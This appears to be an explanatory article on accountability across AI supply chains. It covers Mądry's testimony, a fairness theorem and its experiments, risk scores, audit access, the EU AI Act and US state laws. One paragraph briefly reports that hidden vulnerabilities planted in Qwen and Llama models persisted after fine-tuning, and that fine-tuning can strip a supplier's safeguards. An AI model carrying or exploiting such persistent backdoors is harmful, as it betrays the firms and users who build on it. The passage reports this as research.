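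Prices are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at roughly five- to tenfold a year for a given level of performance, although Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that the rate varies widely between tasks. A firm that always moves to the newest model will save less than this. Even so, $2 is very little compared with the cost of hiring someone or making a mortgage loan, so the cost assumption already looks weak for such decisions. It is more plausible for a service that makes millions of small decisions a day.

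The theorem fits best where a firm cannot query its supplier freely. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, give the example of a bank whose loan model uses a credit score, which is often the output of another company's model. The bank probably can't ask that company to score a thousand slightly different versions of the same customer. Chen and colleagues' method lets separate institutions pass explanations along without sharing their models. It is about ten times faster than general-purpose methods, but its estimates are systematically biased. Theorem 1 assumes errors that average out to zero, so it does not cover this bias.

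### Undoing a supplier's choice

The second case study covers what happens when a downstream firm wants something different from what its supplier built in. Suppose a developer trains a base model so that its output hardly depends on a patient's sex. A second firm fine-tunes it to assess the risk of heart disease, for which sex matters, but does not want the result to depend on ethnicity.

Hopkins and colleagues represent the base model as a weighted sum of features, f_p(x) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(x). Each feature φᵢ is something the model has learned to detect, and wᵢ is the weight it gives to that feature. Fine-tuning keeps the features and learns new weights, so the downstream model is f_v(x) = Σ rᵢφᵢ(x). Theorem 2 then states:

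(ε_v / ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₆

Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights. ε_p is the most that the base model's average output may vary with sex when other relevant information is equal, and ε_v is the same limit for the downstream model. η_v is how much variation with ethnicity the downstream firm will accept.

If the developer has left only a little information about sex in the features, the downstream firm needs large weights to recover it, but large weights also amplify any information about ethnicity. With C₅ = 1, C₆ = 100 and ε_p = 0.01, a firm that wants ε_v = 0.05 needs weights of size 5 or more. If it accepts η_v = 0.1, the weights can be as large as 10, so it can meet both targets. If it insists on η_v = 0.04, the weights cannot exceed 4, so it must relax one of them.

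The constants are less fixed than this example suggests. In the proof, both depend on how the firm divides its weights among the features. A firm with many features to choose from might find a division that restores the effect of sex and barely touches ethnicity, and the upper limit would then be too high to matter. The theorem shows how a supplier's choice can get in a customer's way, but not how often it does or at what cost. (The preprint and the conference version both print f_p in the condition on the downstream model, where the text and the proof require f_v.)

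The experiment used Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The models had to identify the bird, and the background served as the sensitive attribute. Hopkins and colleagues trained base models of a standard design, ResNet18, with fairness penalties of varying strength, then fine-tuned each with a separate fairness penalty. They trained over 10,000 models in total.

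They used three fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires the model to give an answer, say "water bird", equally often for both backgrounds. Equalized false positive rates require it to give that answer wrongly at the same rate for both. Equalized odds require both the false positive rate and the true positive rate to be the same for the two backgrounds.

A stronger fairness penalty in the base model worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that downstream models could achieve. The supplier's choice of fairness criterion affected this trade-off more than the downstream firm's choice, which made only a small difference. Using the same criterion at both stages brought no consistent benefit. Fine-tuning could also undo the effect of the supplier's penalty. Whatever the base model's penalty, some of the models built on it were as unfair as models built on other bases.

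The trade-off could have a simpler cause than the one in the theorem. A strong penalty of any kind may leave a base model with poorer features, and fine-tuning only the final layer, as the researchers did, cannot repair them. Firms that retrain more of the model would have more freedom. The experiment also used a single sensitive attribute with several criteria, while the theorem concerns two attributes. Hopkins and colleagues expect other design choices, including ignoring fairness, to have similar effects, but they tested only fairness penalties.

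Evidence from language models supports the idea that upstream choices last, though it does not test this particular trade-off. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which hidden vulnerabilities that researchers planted in Qwen and Llama models remained after fine-tuning. Useful properties can be more fragile. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses the damage a customer's fine-tuning can do to abilities the developer trained into a model, and reports that early exposure to the relevant data makes those abilities more durable. A single round of fine-tuning may therefore remove a supplier's safeguard while leaving a supplier's flaw in place.

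## Who answers for a system that many firms built

In his House statement, Mądry imagined the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job discrimination law, finding a company's AI hiring policy discriminatory. The fault could lie with the employer, the company that sold the tool, the curator of its data or the developer of the base model. He left it to policymakers to decide who should take the blame, who should fix the problem, and whether every firm in the chain should have to meet specifications or disclose its design process.

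The firm blamed for a biased hiring tool may not be the one that can fix it. If the bias comes from the base model's training data, the employer can stop using the tool but can't correct the model. The model's developer could correct it but may not know that anyone uses it for hiring.

Mądry warned that a layered system could fail "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care." That duty is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and firms are generally liable for negligence only if they breach it. Suppose the developer tests its model on general text, the toolmaker tests its product on past résumés, and the employer follows the instructions. If the combination still rejects qualified people for no good reason, an applicant could lose a negligence suit against each firm.

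The employer may also owe the applicant an explanation, and a chatbot's account of its own reasons does not meet that need. In one of Mądry's examples, ChatGPT answered that no country has a name starting with V and, when challenged, said it was sure. A manager can also give a false explanation, but a court can question the manager under oath. Mądry wanted a new technical and legal framework for AI decisions, which researchers were still developing.

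### His answers in Congress

House members asked mostly about broader dangers. Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's chair, asked whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Mądry said a Terminator-style scenario did not worry him much. He was more afraid of a "mundane" but corrosive harm like that of social media, where companies tune opaque systems for profit. He wondered whether children would learn to reason or simply trust ChatGPT.

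Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, asked why Congress would do better with AI than it had with social media. Mądry called regulation an important tool but said that rushed rules might be premature and still too slow. He wanted officials to first ask companies questions such as how anyone would know whether an algorithm met its objectives and how the public could influence those objectives. Connolly replied that he "wouldn't bet the farm" on quick federal rules, and Mądry said that this was exactly his worry. The answers to Mądry's questions would let regulators compare an algorithm's stated purpose with its results. But he proposed asking large technology companies, which may know little about what a hiring tool's maker did with their model.

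Other members asked about privacy and defense. Mądry told Tim Burchett that AI sometimes fails without the user noticing, and that models given personal data could come to know people better than they know themselves. He told Ro Khanna that bureaucracy had crippled the Defense Department's adoption of AI. He had helped develop a three-day MIT course for national security leaders, and half of it was about managing organizations.

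In his Senate testimony three months later, Mądry focused on how AI could erode "central tenets" that allow society to function, rather than on supply chains. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), he stressed the danger to the information that democratic decisions depend on, because almost anyone could now produce realistic and persuasive content. Another witness, Jennifer DeStefano, described a scammer who had imitated her daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping.

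Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology addressed responsibility more directly. She recommended that developers of tools for high-risk settings disclose how they design the tools and test them for discrimination, among other things, and that victims be able to sue under existing laws.

Mądry repeated his concern about information in a broadcast on Boston's GBH with the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to MIT News, he said that generative AI accelerates misinformation, spam and blackmail. His co-author Sarah Cen returned to accountability in a recorded talk in May 2025. She gave four reasons why dependencies between AI firms matter, one of which was that accountability becomes diffuse.

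### What a risk score leaves out

In August 2023, four of Mądry's co-authors published *Three proposals for regulating AI* without him. The next month he started a separate series in the newsletter Thoughts on AI Policy, which he wrote with Cen, James Siderius, Cosimo Fabrizio and the legal scholar Martha Minow.

Many AI tools give a decision-maker a risk score, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues compare such a score to a forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain. The forecast could mean rain for a fifth of the day, rain on 20 out of 100 days with the same conditions, or two meteorologists in ten expecting rain. A hiring score of 20 percent is even less clear. It might reflect the applicant's abilities, or it might be low because the only other chemistry graduate at the company did badly. The applicant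 could respond to the second reason, but only if the employer knew about it. Even the designers may not know what the score means, since the "probabilities" that many neural networks produce are only numbers between 0 and 1.

An employer could try to check the scores against results. If the scores are accurate, about one in five people who score 20 percent should succeed in the job. But employers see results only for people they hire, and they rarely hire people with low scores.

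Developers could instead adjust the score to the person reading it. If an employer tends to underrate women, the tool could raise women's scores to make the employer's decisions more accurate. The authors think this makes sense in many settings but object that it hides information. In their medical example, a tool raises a patient's reported risk from 0.7 to 0.9 because the doctor usually avoids surgery and most patients fail to keep to a diet. A patient who would have kept to the diet may then choose surgery because of the inflated number. The adjustment also makes it less clear who is responsible, since the doctor still makes the recommendation but the designer has deliberately influenced it.

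Cen and colleagues prefer written specifications. A designer would list the system's inputs and outputs, what the outputs mean and how the system calculates them, its training data and its main parts. Users would also hear about every update. This could help divide liability. If the specification lists the careers of software engineers as the training data, an employer who uses the tool to select nurses has ignored a warning. If it describes the training data wrongly, the seller is at fault.

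But a seller can specify only what it knows. Developers have overlooked some of their own models' dependencies, and suppliers sometimes change a base model without warning. A duty on the seller would therefore leave gaps unless suppliers also had to pass the same information down the chain.

### What an auditor can learn

In an audit, someone other than an AI system's developer checks the system against a stated requirement. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues ask how little access an auditor needs. They distinguish four kinds of access, the last of which has two versions.

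| Access | What an auditor can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the data came from, and whether the developer cleaned and balanced it | The same data can produce both discriminatory and fair models |
| Training procedure | The type of model, the goal of its training and possible causes of a fault | It exposes the most trade secrets and does not reveal how the final model behaves |
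| Untrained model | The system's structure, inputs and outputs | The same structure can produce many different models |
| Trained model, queries only | How the system responds to any input the auditor chooses | It does not show which choices led to a decision, and unlimited queries could let someone copy the model |
| Trained model in full | All of the above row, plus how small changes to an input affect the result | A leak could cost the developer its competitive advantage |

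The authors favor queries, often called black-box access, which they compare to crash-testing a car. Auditors could add limited access of the other kinds, and large companies could face stricter requirements than small ones. How much access auditors need depends on what they are investigating. Input and output data may be enough to detect unlawful discrimination, according to *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy. Some commenters told the agency that studying malicious uses of advanced AI would require much more access.

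Black-box access suits the EEOC's part of Mądry's example. An auditor could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. That could show that the tool discriminates, but not which firm caused it. To find out, the auditor would also have to test the résumé reader and the base model, and could still miss a fault that arises only when the two work together.

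### Other accounts of responsibility

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, build on the older idea that algorithmic systems are the work of "many hands". They argue that the contributors now often belong to separate organizations connected by flows of data, and that outcomes depend on how these organizations work together. An inquiry into one developer could therefore miss the cause of a harm. They share Mądry's conclusion, but he put more weight on the models' technical properties.

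David Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, many of whom did not think it was their job, or within their power, to answer the questions in guidelines for responsible AI. Some left that work to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. The group is too small to show how common this attitude is, but the interviews suggest that some failures may happen because each firm assumes another has done the checking. Mądry's explanation, in which every firm takes proper care, is more forgiving.

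Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues ask instead what can happen after a harm, and distinguish four responses. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it occurs. (The 2025 paper with Mądry uses "recourse" more narrowly, for changes the applicant can make.)

The distinction helps with the hiring example because different firms can respond in different ways, and looking for one responsible firm would hide their separate duties. The employer can stop using the tool and reconsider the people it rejected. The employer and the seller can both compensate those people. If the fault lies in the base model, only its developer can correct it for everyone.

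Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues apply their scheme to a healthcare supply chain in three simplified markets: one in which a firm controls several successive stages, one in which firms at the same stage combine, and one with open competition. They argue that a firm's position and power affect both the likelihood of harm and the response to it. For instance, a hospital that buys everything from one company would know whom to blame but might not be able to afford to switch suppliers.

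### Duties upstream or downstream

The case for putting duties on upstream developers is strongest where there are few of them and a mistake would be catastrophic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten US firms that build the most advanced systems. A regulator can supervise ten firms far more closely than the thousands that use their models, and a correction to a base model can benefit every firm that uses it. But the proposal is about dangers such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it does not establish that the same firms should answer for every biased hiring decision.

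The argument for placing duties on deployers, the organizations that put a system to use, is that risks depend on context. NTIA's *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain* points out that developers cannot identify every risk before release, that fine-tuning can make a danger better or worse, and that people use systems in ways nobody intended. The agency also says that some models should not be deployed without an independent evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* adds that designing a base model well does not settle whether a particular application should exist. Regulating only base models would also burden trivial uses, such as an image generator adapted to recommend clothes.

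These arguments are compatible because they concern different risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) treats the responsibilities of developers and deployers as distinct. The institute also wants regulators to require that information and means of redress flow both up and down the chain.

The simplest rule for a rejected job applicant would hold the employer responsible first and let it recover the cost from its suppliers. That could work for a large bank with good lawyers. But a small company that buys access on a dominant supplier's standard terms would probably bear the loss itself, so leaving everything to contracts would favor the most powerful firms.

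### What the law now requires

The EU AI Act gives each level of the chain its own duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation for regulators. They must also give firms that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers of less powerful open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

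A firm that fine-tunes a model rarely takes on the developer's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally apply those duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as went into the original model. The maker of the summarizer in Mądry's diagram would use far less than that.

The Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk, so their sellers have heavier duties, including risk management, data checks and testing. Suppliers must agree in writing to give the seller the information and technical access it needs. Employers must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and have a competent person oversee it. If an employer puts its own name on the tool or substantially changes it, the employer takes over the seller's duties. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set August 2026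 as the start for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

Mądry asked whether each firm should meet specifications and share information, and on paper Europe has answered yes. It has also made the employer responsible for explanations, but a right to an explanation doesn't guarantee an accurate one, and errors can grow along a chain of models. Compensation is less settled. The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including components, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. If several firms are liable, an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive allows claims for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

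US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026). Their paper, *Mapping AI Policy*, proposes sorting such laws by the harm they address, the design of the rule and the actor it targets. Several recent laws target large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks and the reporting of incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

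These laws partly answer the auditing question, but they mainly cover catastrophes. California's definition covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A biased hiring tool would not meet that definition, no matter how many employers used it.

Mądry's example therefore still falls mainly under discrimination law, which can hold an employer liable for unequal effects it did not intend. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so the EEOC is now less likely to make the finding he imagined. Applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued Workday, which sells hiring software, rather than the employers that used it. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling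 opened a way to sue the seller of a tool, though it did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. A base-model developer that never screens applicants for an employer would be much harder to describe as that employer's agent.
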